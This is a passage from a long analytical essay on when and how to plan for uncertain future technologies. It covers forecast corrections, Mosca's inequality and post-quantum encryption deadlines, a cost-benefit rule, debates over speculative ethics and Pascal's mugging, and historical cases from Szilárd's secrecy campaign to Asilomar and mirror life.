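| Wider range | 2031 | 2040 | 2067 |
| Wider range and a 15% chance of never | 2032 | 2043 | Never reached |

The correction moves the 50 per cent date three years later and the 10 per cent date one year earlier. Distrusting long-range forecasts doesn't mean pushing every date back, because a less reliable forecast also gives less reason to rule out an early arrival. Planners who care about the first serious chance of harm therefore have no reason to worry less just because forecasters are often wrong.

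Known delays still limit how far the early date can move. A drug that has not yet entered human trials is unlikely to be on sale in 2031 if trials take most of a decade, even if forecasts in general are unreliable. The planner should widen the range only as far as the technical evidence allows, then record the new dates beside the old ones so that someone can later check whether the correction helped.

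## Deciding whether planning should begin now

A planner who has estimated when a technology will arrive still has to decide when to start preparing. A ministry that is fairly sure a technology will arrive in 15 years may do best to wait ten years before planning, while one that thinks a technology is unlikely may already be late. The right time to start depends on how long preparation takes, how much more an early start would achieve than a later one, and what else the planners could do with their time.

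### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, users have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners had no way to foresee cities built around driving. By the time anyone could, millions of people needed their cars to get to work.

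Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. Believers can use this to argue for starting early, and sceptics can use it to argue that early rules will address the wrong problems. Collingridge concluded that people who expect to be wrong should favour decisions they can easily correct, and should keep looking for signs of error.

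The balance differs between technologies. A rule requiring embryo-screening companies to publish how well their scores work between siblings would be easy to write and amend, and the product is already on sale. Rules written now for a memory implant would probably regulate the wrong device, since nobody knows what signal it would send. But sometimes harm begins before the technology exists, and waiting to learn more lets that harm continue.

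### Mosca's inequality

Encryption is the clearest case of such harm. Much secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without having shared one before. Its common forms depend on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. RSA-2048, for example, is secure only while nobody can find the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve such problems quickly. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to threaten real encryption.

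Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them when a capable quantum computer arrives, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* points out that a later upgrade cannot protect data that attackers have already captured.

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a rule with three numbers. Let *x* be the years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to move to new encryption, and *z* the years until the machine arrives. An organisation has to act now if

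*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption takes 8 years, and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years. Since 10 + 8 is 18, the hospital is already three years late. If it starts switching today, it will still be sending messages with the old encryption until year 8, and those sent between years 5 and 8 will become readable too soon. For example, a message sent in year 6 has to stay secret until year 16, but an attacker can read it in year 15.

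Nobody knows *z*, so the hospital should use a range of values. The next table shows how many years' worth of messages would become readable too soon, assuming the machine is equally likely to arrive in 10, 15 or 25 years.

| Machine arrives in | Hospital starts now | Hospital starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 | 13 |
| 15 years | 3 | 8 |
| 25 years | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 7 |

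A single middle date can also be falsely reassuring. If the records had to stay secret for only 5 years, the sum would be 13, and a hospital that used 15 for *z* would think it had two years to spare. But if the machine came in 10 years, which has a one-in-three chance under this range, three years' worth of messages would be exposed.

### Official deadlines for new encryption

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024. Under its final timetable, described in Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST will "deprecate" quantum-vulnerable encryption methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* explains that users may keep a deprecated method if they accept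 some risk, but may not use a disallowed one to protect anything.

| Who | Deadline | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2029 | Its own systems |
| US government | End of 2030 | How the most sensitive civilian systems agree on secret keys |
| US government | End of 2031 | Digital signatures in the same systems |
| Britain | 2031 | The highest-priority services |
| US government and Britain | 2035 | Everything else |

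The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre, as UA.News' *Britain plans post-quantum cryptography transition by 2035* reports. American national security systems follow separate rules.

Mosca's inequality helps explain why signatures can wait a year longer. A signature proves who sent a message or a software update, and it contains no secret that someone could record now and decrypt later. So *x* is usually zero, and an organisation only has to finish switching to new signatures before the quantum computer arrives. A device that will spend 15 years in the field and can't change how it checks signatures is an exception, because *x* is then the device's working life.

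The deadlines are less cautious than they look. Even if an agency meets the 2030 deadline, a file it sent the day before using the old encryption may have to stay secret until 2040. The agency is therefore betting that no machine able to break that encryption will arrive in the next 14 years. NIST also says that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the first standard to full use. Counted from 2024, that would mean finishing between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the 2035 deadline would require a migration near the fast end of that range.

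Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025, Gidney cut this to under a million qubits running for less than a week. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for a machine made of individual atoms, with the larger machine doing more of the work in parallel. Breaking a common cryptographic method based on elliptic curves would take about 19,000 to 26,000.

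*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, October 2026) gives the lowest of these estimates for RSA-2048, about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, and the calculation assumes that this kind of error never happens. With about 611,000 cat qubits, the same job would take an hour and a quarter.

These figures assume different hardware and error rates, so the fall from a million to 23,000 does not mean that the machine is 40 times closer. Nobody has built any of the machines they describe. In 2025 physicists at the California Institute of Technology held about 6,100 atoms in one array, but they did not run a long calculation on them. Still, better algorithms can bring the arrival date forward without any progress in the laboratory, and an attacker's government might not announce its progress. Both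 are reasons to give the early end of the range more weight.

Advances in AI could bring the date forward as well. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 three American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts agreed that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to the new methods.

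Anthropic had published a theoretical result a few days earlier that made it less certain which new method to choose. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes the result as a way for quantum computers to attack even post-quantum encryption. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. The National Security Agency did not change those standards.

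An organisation deciding when to replace its encryption faces Collingridge's dilemma. If it moves early, it may adopt a method that later proves weak, but waiting for certainty leaves more years of messages that attackers could read. Some of the work is useful whichever method it ends up using. It has to find out where it uses encryption before it can replace any of it, and if it builds its systems so that engineers can swap one method for another, it can correct a bad choice easily.

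### When early planning is worth its cost

Mosca's inequality shows when delay causes harm, but not whether preventing the harm is worth the money. For that, a planner has to compare early work with other uses of the same effort. Early planning is worth funding when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *k* × *C*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the technology arrives within the planning horizon | 10% |
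| *L* | Loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared | 100 |
| *e* | Share of that loss that people can avert only by starting early | 0.2 |
| *k* | Loss averted per unit of cost in the best alternative | 3 |
| *C* | Cost of the early work | 1 |

The left side is the loss that an early start averts on average, and the right side is the loss that the same money would avert elsewhere. In the example, an early start averts 20 units if the technology arrives, and the alternative averts 3 units for certain. The two sides are equal when *p* is 3/20, or 15 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, an early start averts only 2 units on average, so the planner should fund the alternative.

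All these numbers are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Chance of arrival needed | Does 10% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | No |
| Loss of 200 | 7.5% | Yes |
| Loss of 50 | 30% | No |
| Early start averts 40% of the loss | 7.5% | Yes |
| Early start averts 2% of the loss | 150% | No, and nor would certainty |
| Alternative averts 1.5 per unit of cost | 7.5% | Yes |
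| Alternative averts 6 per unit of cost | 30% | No |
| Same benefit at half the cost | 7.5% | Yes |
| Same benefit at twice the cost | 30% | No |

The value of *e* deserves more argument than it usually gets. Believers and sceptics argue mostly about *p* and *L*, yet if an early start averts only 2 per cent of the loss, early planning is not worthwhile even for a technology that is certain to arrive. Planning for the effect of embryo selection on the labour market probably has a low *e*, because the effect is so far off that a labour ministry could wait ten years and lose almost nothing. For messages that attackers are recording now, *e* is high, because a late start cannot protect the messages already recorded.

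A planner should also treat the cost as variable. Suppose a tenth of the budget would pay for one official to follow the research and draft outline rules, and would secure a quarter of the benefit. This small plan costs 0.1 and averts 5 units if the technology arrives, so it is worth funding if the chance of arrival is at least 6 per cent. Spending the remaining 0.9 averts the other 15 units and is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 18 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the planner should fund the small plan and refuse the rest, even though the full plan would not be worth funding as a single package.

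Correcting a forecast for overconfidence can also change the decision. The hypothetical forecaster whose 80 per cent ranges contained the true value only 60 per cent of the time gave a technology a 10 per cent chance of arriving within seven years. Widening the range to correct for this raises the chance to 20 per cent, and allowing for a 15 per cent chance that the technology never arrives lowers it to 17 per cent. With a seven-year horizon, the corrected estimate passes the 15 per cent threshold that the original missed.

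### Waiting for a warning

The alternative to planning now is often to wait for a trigger, an observable event the planner has chosen in advance. Waiting saves money if the technology never comes, but the trigger may come too late or be a false alarm.

Suppose the technology has a 20 per cent chance of arriving, and the loss, the cost and the alternative are the same as before. Work that starts now would avert 30 units of loss if the technology arrives. If the planner waits, a usable warning comes in 80 per cent of the cases where the technology arrives, and work that starts then averts 25 units. False alarms come in 10 per cent of the cases where it does not arrive.

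| | Start now | Wait for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss averted | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 |
| Chance of having to pay | 100% | 16% + 8% = 24% |
| What the money would avert elsewhere | 3 | 0.72 |
| Net gain | 3 | 3.28 |

Waiting is slightly better than starting now, because it gives up 2 units of protection on average but frees money that averts 2.28 units of harm elsewhere. If usable warnings came only half the time, the net gain from waiting would fall to 1.96, less than starting now would gain, and the planner should start now. The planner should also start now if the chance of arrival were 50 per cent, because an early start would then gain 12 units, compared with 8.65 from waiting.

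When later work is possible, *e* in the general rule covers only what starting now adds. With the same numbers, starting now averts 30 units if the technology arrives, but waiting would avert 20 on average, so *e* is 0.1, not 0.3. Likewise, *C* is only the extra cost of starting now. A planner who counts everything that preparation could achieve at any date as a benefit of starting early will start too many things too early.

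Warnings work badly when the harm comes before anyone can see the technology, as with recorded messages, when the last steps of development are quick, or when governments act only after a disaster. Ari Schwartz, who directs cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, told American congressional staff in November 2026 that policymakers tend to pay for security improvements after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said, according to MeriTalk.

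### The dispute over scarce attention

Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is a scarce resource is an argument about *k*, the value of the best alternative. Nordmann and Rip (2009) developed it in *Mind the gap revisited*, with evidence from the ethics of nanotechnology. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind the science. By 2009 the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought a new gap had opened, because most of this work was about devices such as mind-reading machines and too little was about changes already under way.

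Nordmann and Rip noted that ethicists wrote about the privacy of thoughts but mostly overlooked that deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease, could also alter moods and even personalities. Ethicists also worried that new diagnostic tests would find diseases nobody could treat. Nordmann and Rip replied that more data does not improve diagnosis until someone shows what causes the disease. They added that remote monitoring got little attention, though it was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors.

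Nordmann and Rip also explained why the bias might persist. When philosophers discuss the ethics of a technology, they make its promises more believable, so its most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate. Few institutions check those promises or hold anyone accountable for them. Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to examine the quality of promises, and to study particular technologies such as antibacterial surfaces instead of a coming industrial revolution.

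The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered the earlier version of this argument in 2008. She judged a topic by how much good attention to it would do, with likelihood as only one factor. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) quotes her claim that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them brings the best net benefits. Roache's example was a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it destroyed the Earth.

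Under the rule, Roache was right that nobody can reject a topic by looking at *p* alone. But her principle doesn't justify any particular speculation unless someone shows that *L* and *e* are large enough to make up for a low *p*. Nordmann and Rip can accept the principle and still insist that nobody has shown this for mind-reading machines.

### Hansson's limits on speculation

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts far-fetched examples in basic moral theory if the theory is meant to cover such cases. In applied ethics, he thinks they can do harm by drawing attention away from urgent problems. He mainly criticizes what he calls the mere possibility argument, in which someone concludes that nobody should do A because A can lead to B and B would be terrible.

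Such an argument is sometimes good enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol, points it at his head and says he will pull the trigger for fun, a friend can reasonably stop him because the pistol may be loaded. This is consistent with the rule, since he loses nothing by not pulling the trigger.

But people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments, and many support opposite conclusions. Any new drug might have a lethal side effect nobody predicted, but people might also die if it isn't developed. The few possibilities that reach public debate are often the ones with passionate or wealthy backers. Fears also persist after the evidence no longer supports them. In the early 1980s, many countries imposed lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men. Hansson reports that many still kept them in 2020, although tests had made a lifetime ban unnecessary.

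Hansson recommends rebutting such arguments with evidence. Studies have found no difference in autism between children who received the MMR vaccine and those who did not, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism by which the vaccine could cause it. Critics can still say that the vaccine might cause autism in someone, but it is just as possible, in the same empty sense, that the vaccine protects against autism or that riding a merry-go-round causes it.

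The fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth was refuted in a similar way. Particles from space constantly hit the planet with the same or higher energies and have not destroyed it. This answer is better than refusing to speculate, because someone had to take the possibility seriously long enough to find the evidence against it. A few physicists did this in a short time, and the possibility deserved about that much attention.

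### Later defences of speculative bioethics

In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) distinguishes speculative ethics, which argues from imagined cases, from anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with systematic study of what might happen. He recommends anticipatory ethics for practical policy. He responds to the view that present problems come first by arguing that a headache today matters less than advanced cancer a year from now.

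Rueda finds the argument about priorities harder to dismiss. He accepts that other problems probably matter more than future enhancement and that ethicists should therefore give enhancement less attention. But they can still give it some, and many of the same researchers also study vaccine distribution and unfair patent rules. He then gives four reasons to keep funding the work: it respects academic freedom, it fits concerns people already have about justice and equality, it could help steer the technology, and its methods have improved.

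Only the third of these reasons bears directly on planning. Academic freedom is a reason to let a philosopher study posthuman futures, but it does not show that a health ministry should fund the study from its planning budget. The third reason depends on early ethical work changing how a technology develops, which is a claim about *e*. Rueda says the work is cheap and the possible gain huge, but he does not estimate either.

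Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend speculation about a technology even if it never arrives. Researchers have imagined how hospitals would use an artificial placenta, a device that continues a pregnancy outside the body, and have argued that white women would get a choice while black women would be pressured to use it. Imagining the device draws attention to unequal treatment in pregnancy care today.

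To include this kind of benefit in the calculation, add it to the left side as a separate term, not multiplied by *p*. If early work averts 1 unit of harm whatever happens, the technology in the original example has to supply only the other 2, and the threshold falls from 15 per cent to 10. The planner should still ask whether studying present care directly could have produced the same benefit.

Johnson and Romanis also argue that speculation is useful preparation for practical work. One of their examples is the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Yet they report that the legal cases about such cars had mostly concerned a less dramatic question, the driver's responsibility. For speculative work to be good, they say, researchers should state what is not yet possible, explain why they are discussing it, and avoid foreshortening,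 which means assuming that the technology will or should arrive.

### Premises that evidence could settle

Much of this dispute sounds like a disagreement about values, but several of its premises are empirical.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Speculative work displaces more useful work | What the same researchers and funders did before and after new grants |
| The neglected present problems are more serious | Counts of the people affected and how badly |
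| Ethical debate makes a technology's promises more believable | Experiments with readers, or funding before and after such debates |
| Early work changes the outcome | Past technologies for which some countries prepared and others did not |

The evidence for the first premise is weak. Rueda reports that enhancement has grown faster than any other subject in bioethics, and that a search for "human enhancement" finds more publications than a search for "poverty ethics". But growth in one subject doesn't show that another shrank, and people who write about poverty may use other words for it. Rueda also notes that the number of researchers is growing, so attention is limited but not fixed.

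The second premise has had a mixed history. Nordmann and Rip chose personality change after deep-brain stimulation as a real problem that ethicists were neglecting. Ethicists then took it up, but in 2018 the bioethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that the concern had itself become a speculative bubble and needed better evidence. Hansson accepts that unwanted psychological changes seem rare in present uses but thinks the worry is justified for new implants and for other parts of the brain. So a topic is not well chosen just because the technology exists. The privacy of thought, in contrast, has become a somewhat more practical question since researchers decoded sentences that patients only imagined saying.

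Other premises are value judgments, which no study will settle. People disagree about how much to weigh harm to future generations against harm to people alive now, and about whether preventing a disaster matters more than relieving the same amount of ordinary suffering. These judgments affect *L* and *k*, so two planners who agree on every fact can still reach different decisions, but they should be able to say which number they disagree about.

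### Pascal's mugging

The rule gives absurd results when the stakes are enormous and the chance is tiny. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom published a dialogue about it in 2009. In the dialogue, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a magical reward. Pascal thinks this almost impossible, so the mugger offers a bigger reward. He can always name one big enough to outweigh whatever small probability Pascal gives it.

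The same thing happens to a planner who lets *L* grow without limit. If *L* is 10<sup>15</sup> and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the threshold falls to about 1 in 67 trillion. No reference class can show whether a story's probability is that low or a thousand times lower. The decision would then depend on the size of the number the storyteller chose, and the storyteller could raise it without evidence.

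The direction of the effect is also unknown. An action with a 1 in 67 trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe may have a similar chance of causing one, as Hansson's point about opposite possibilities suggests. A planner who compares many such actions will also tend to pick the one whose value is most overestimated.

Philosophers and others have proposed several repairs, including ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, because such men ignored that risk. But whether a danger falls below the cut-off depends on how a planner describes it. If a planner divides a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance into 20 equally likely ways it could happen, each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and the planner would ignore them all. The choice of time period causes the same problem.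 A flood with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year falls below the cut-off, but its chance over a century is about 1 in 200.

Another fix is to cap *L*, so that beyond some point a larger loss counts for no more. This stops the mugger, whose offers soon reach the cap. But the planner then treats a disaster that reaches the cap and one ten times worse as equally bad, and any particular cap is hard to justify.

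The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate an action would supposedly decide, since few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many. A claim then gains no weight merely because it involves more people. The objection is that some people really are in such positions, such as an officer who has to judge whether a missile warning is genuine. If the penalty is large enough, no evidence could convince them that they are.

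Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that people should combine any striking estimate with what they already know about similar projects, and give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. Suppose projects usually avert 3 units of harm per unit of cost, with a standard deviation of 3, and a rough calculation puts a new project at 10,000, with a standard error of 10,000. If both follow bell curves, the combined estimate is about 3.001, almost the same as before the calculation. An estimate of 20 with a standard error of 5 would raise it to 7.5. This matches how sensible people treat wild claims, but it assumes that the value of projects follows a bell curve, which makes outstanding projects almost impossible, even though smallpox eradication was one. A planner who expects a few such projects should discount a striking estimate less.

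All of these repairs have awkward results. For practical planning, Karnofsky's is the most useful because it lets evidence change the answer gradually and rewards people for making their estimates more reliable.

### Whether active pursuit makes a difference

Active research can set a technology apart from the promise in Pascal's mugging, because outsiders can check its laboratories, budgets and record of progress, none of which the mugger has. Advanced AI has all three. Using only the history of research effort, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was 8 per cent, much higher than the chance of many events people insure their houses against.

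Active research into a technology does not justify planning for it without evidence that the technology is possible. In the late 1960s, several laboratories studied "polywater", a supposed new form of water, and a 1969 letter to *Nature* warned that it might spread and replace all natural water. There was no such danger, because the substance turned out not to exist. The chemistry made the fear unreasonable, regardless of how much research was under way.

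Even when the risk of a disaster is substantial, the chance that a particular action will prevent it can be tiny. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does, so that the overall risk is 2 per cent. If one official's memo has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that disaster, the overall chance that it will do so is 1 in 50 million. The official may then defend the memo by multiplying that figure by the number of people who might ever be born. This is the same method the mugger uses, although the official has better evidence for the first step.

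Making a small contribution to a large effort is different from paying the mugger. If 10,000 people working together had a 2 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, an equal share would be 1 in 500,000 each. Justifying that share doesn't require enormous stakes, because the group can judge the whole effort by its 2 per cent chance of success. The planner should therefore ask whether the effort would have a reasonable chance of helping if everyone needed for it took part. The mugger's promise fails this test because it would still be incredible if 10,000 people paid.

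The planner can test *L* by replacing it with a loss on the scale of past disasters, such as the deaths from a severe pandemic, and leaving out future generations. If early planning still passes, the case for it does not depend on astronomical stakes. If it passes only when *L* includes trillions of people who may never live, the planner should look for better evidence before committing a large budget.

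## Choosing what kind of planning to do and when to stop

A planner who concludes that early work is worth doing must still choose what kind. The options range from reading the research once a year to asking scientists not to do it. The table lists them roughly in order of cost and of how hard they are to undo.

| Form of planning | Cost and reversibility | Evidence it needs | How it goes wrong |
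|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A few days a year; easy to stop | Some active pursuit, and no good reason to think the technology impossible | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Small research programme | A few salaries for a few years; fairly easy to stop | A question whose answer would change a decision | The question has no possible end, so neither does the programme |
| Preparation useful in many futures | Varies widely; little waste if the technology never comes | Mainly evidence that the work helps with present problems | Agencies relabel what they already wanted to do |
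| Commitments tied to triggers | Cheap until the trigger, then sometimes very expensive | Reason to expect a visible warning in time to act | The trigger is vague or late, or the people bound by it rewrite it |
| Restraint on the research itself | Lost benefits and lost time, which nobody can give back | A specific, severe and hard-to-reverse harm, and a way to get the capable groups to comply | One group refuses, or the rule blocks useful work and outlives the danger |

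Preparation that is useful in many futures needs the least evidence about the technology, because it helps even if the technology never arrives. For example, a hospital must list where it uses encryption before it can meet Mosca's inequality, and while making the list it will also find old systems that ordinary criminals could break into.

Even a small chance of harm may justify restraint if the loss would be permanent and the research has little other use. But Hansson's objection to arguments from mere possibility means that restraint needs a much more detailed account of the harm than monitoring does.

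### Monitoring at fixed horizons

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, asks researchers what they expect in their fields within 5, 10 and 25 years. It publishes their answers as a "radar" of emerging science, now in its fifth edition according to GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights*. GESDA's page on cognitive enhancement divides the subject into four branches, and the table gives some of the forecasts for each.

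| Branch | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the brain produces thought | Sensors and wearables that imitate brain circuits | Working models of well-understood brain systems | Models that help predict the results of treatment |
| Reading mental states | AI that combines data from many people to read complex states | Regulating some states, such as depressed mood | Implants that read and regulate many states |
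| Altering brain activity | A full atlas of human brain cells | Approved therapies that use light or sound to control brain cells | Safe, flexible implant materials, with uses that include enhancement |
| Linking brains to artificial systems | Implants with 10,000 electrodes, for spinal injuries | Up to 50,000 electrodes, for pain and mood | Millions of electrodes, for enhancement and memory loss |

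Implants that enhance the brain appear only in the last column. A health ministry that trusts these forecasts has reason to keep following the research, but not to draft licensing rules for a memory implant this year.

Some of the entries are easy to check. Neuralink's implant had 1,024 electrodes in early 2026, so reaching 10,000 in five years would take growth of about 58 per cent a year, or roughly 2,500 electrodes after two years. A monitor could report then whether the field is keeping pace. But a monitor who tracks only the electrode count will report steady progress even though a memory implant might be no closer, because researchers don't yet know what signal to send.

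The year that a fixed horizon refers to also changes with each edition. A five-year forecast is about 2031 in a 2026 edition and about 2032 in a 2027 edition. If an entry stays in the ten-year column for five editions, its forecast date has slipped by a year each year, even though the entry looks the same. The monitor should record the calendar year of every forecast and add a probability, since GESDA's entries have none.

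GESDA also scores each topic for "anticipation potential", meaning the opportunity to turn early attention into a good outcome. It intends the scores to counter a bias towards today's trends. Devices that alter brain activity score lower partly because doctors already use some of them. The score is therefore closer to an estimate of what an early start would add than to the probability that the technology will arrive, and a planner who read it as a probability would rank the topics wrongly.

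### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled the Nazis to England, wondered how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realized that if one particle striking a nucleus freed two more, the process could multiply into a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another.

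The historian Spencer Weart (1976) reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms Szilárd was considering at the time. Szilárd foresaw that action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

News of uranium fission reached Szilárd in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep related work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. On 2 February, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists discuss the matter privately. He added that a cable might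 follow, but weeks passed without one, and in March Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons, the particles a chain reaction would need.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and agreed to delay their own papers. On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a better plan. Scientists would still send papers to journals to protect their claim to a discovery, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed to take part, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

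Joliot refused because he believed in open science, did not expect everyone to comply, and knew his group could lose credit and funding if others published first. The cable from Paris also cited an American news report about neutrons, which the French took to mean that the secret was already out. The report was about a different and harmless effect. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*. Weart's version is more convincing because he quotes the cable.

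On 22 April 1939 the French group published its estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The paper prompted official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The second attempt worked. By 1940 Europe was at war, and the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him doubtful papers before printing them. His committee had no legal power, but within weeks it controlled what American physicists published about fission. Fermi had also reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would be suitable for a reactor. German scientists later concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to a rare material, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. APS News (2024) reports that the journals printed the withheld papers in 1946.

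Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, says the patent achieved neither of its possible aims, secrecy or military attention. The later secrecy probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

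Szilárd recognized the danger years before his colleagues, but his plan required every capable laboratory to agree, so one refusal defeated it. Breit succeeded when war had changed physicists' minds and a few editors handled nearly all important American papers. A planner who proposes restraint should look for a similar bottleneck.

### Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from almost any two organisms. Some feared they might accidentally create dangerous microbes, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the risk. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium despite many protests.

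About 150 scientists met with lawyers, officials and journalists at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Working with little data, they recommended that research resume under strict guidelines, with stronger precautions for riskier experiments and a few experiments postponed. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

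The feared microbes never appeared. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Officials relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and after 20 years most such experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer helped organise the meeting, so they are not neutral judges of it, but the relaxation is a matter of record. Such relaxation is also unusual, and Berg and Singer complained that governments often keep strict rules after learning that a risk is minimal.

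Asilomar is weaker evidence for long-range planning than its reputation suggests. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that the participants were worried about experiments they could already do. One of the organisers told her they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. They also deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

Grace doubts that the guidelines would have been enough if the danger had been extreme. Containment that reduces accidents without preventing them is useful only against harms that people can survive. Suppose a microbe escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better precautions halve the rate. The precautions prevent half the harm if the microbe causes a stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

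The precautions did improve general laboratory safety, which had suffered as scientists without training in handling microbes entered the field. The meeting may also have helped scientists avoid legislation. People disagree about whether that was good. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that letting scientists govern themselves won public acquiescence for a time but eventually created distrust.

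### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one and published a 299-page technical report in support. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread without the usual natural checks. Several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risk.

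One estimate was that the capability to create mirror life was at least ten years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a RAND paper by Glickstein and colleagues (2026), estimates ten to 30 years. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by researchers who organised a meeting on the subject in Singapore in September 2026, describes the response so far.

| Date | Response |
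|---|---|
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers call the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommend a global forum on rules |
| By October 2026 | UNESCO's bioethics committee calls for a precautionary global moratorium |
| July 2026 | The United States bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms |
| October 2026 | No binding global ban; many funding rules don't reach private research |

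At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not set out policy responses. The American funding rule is at least a partial exception.

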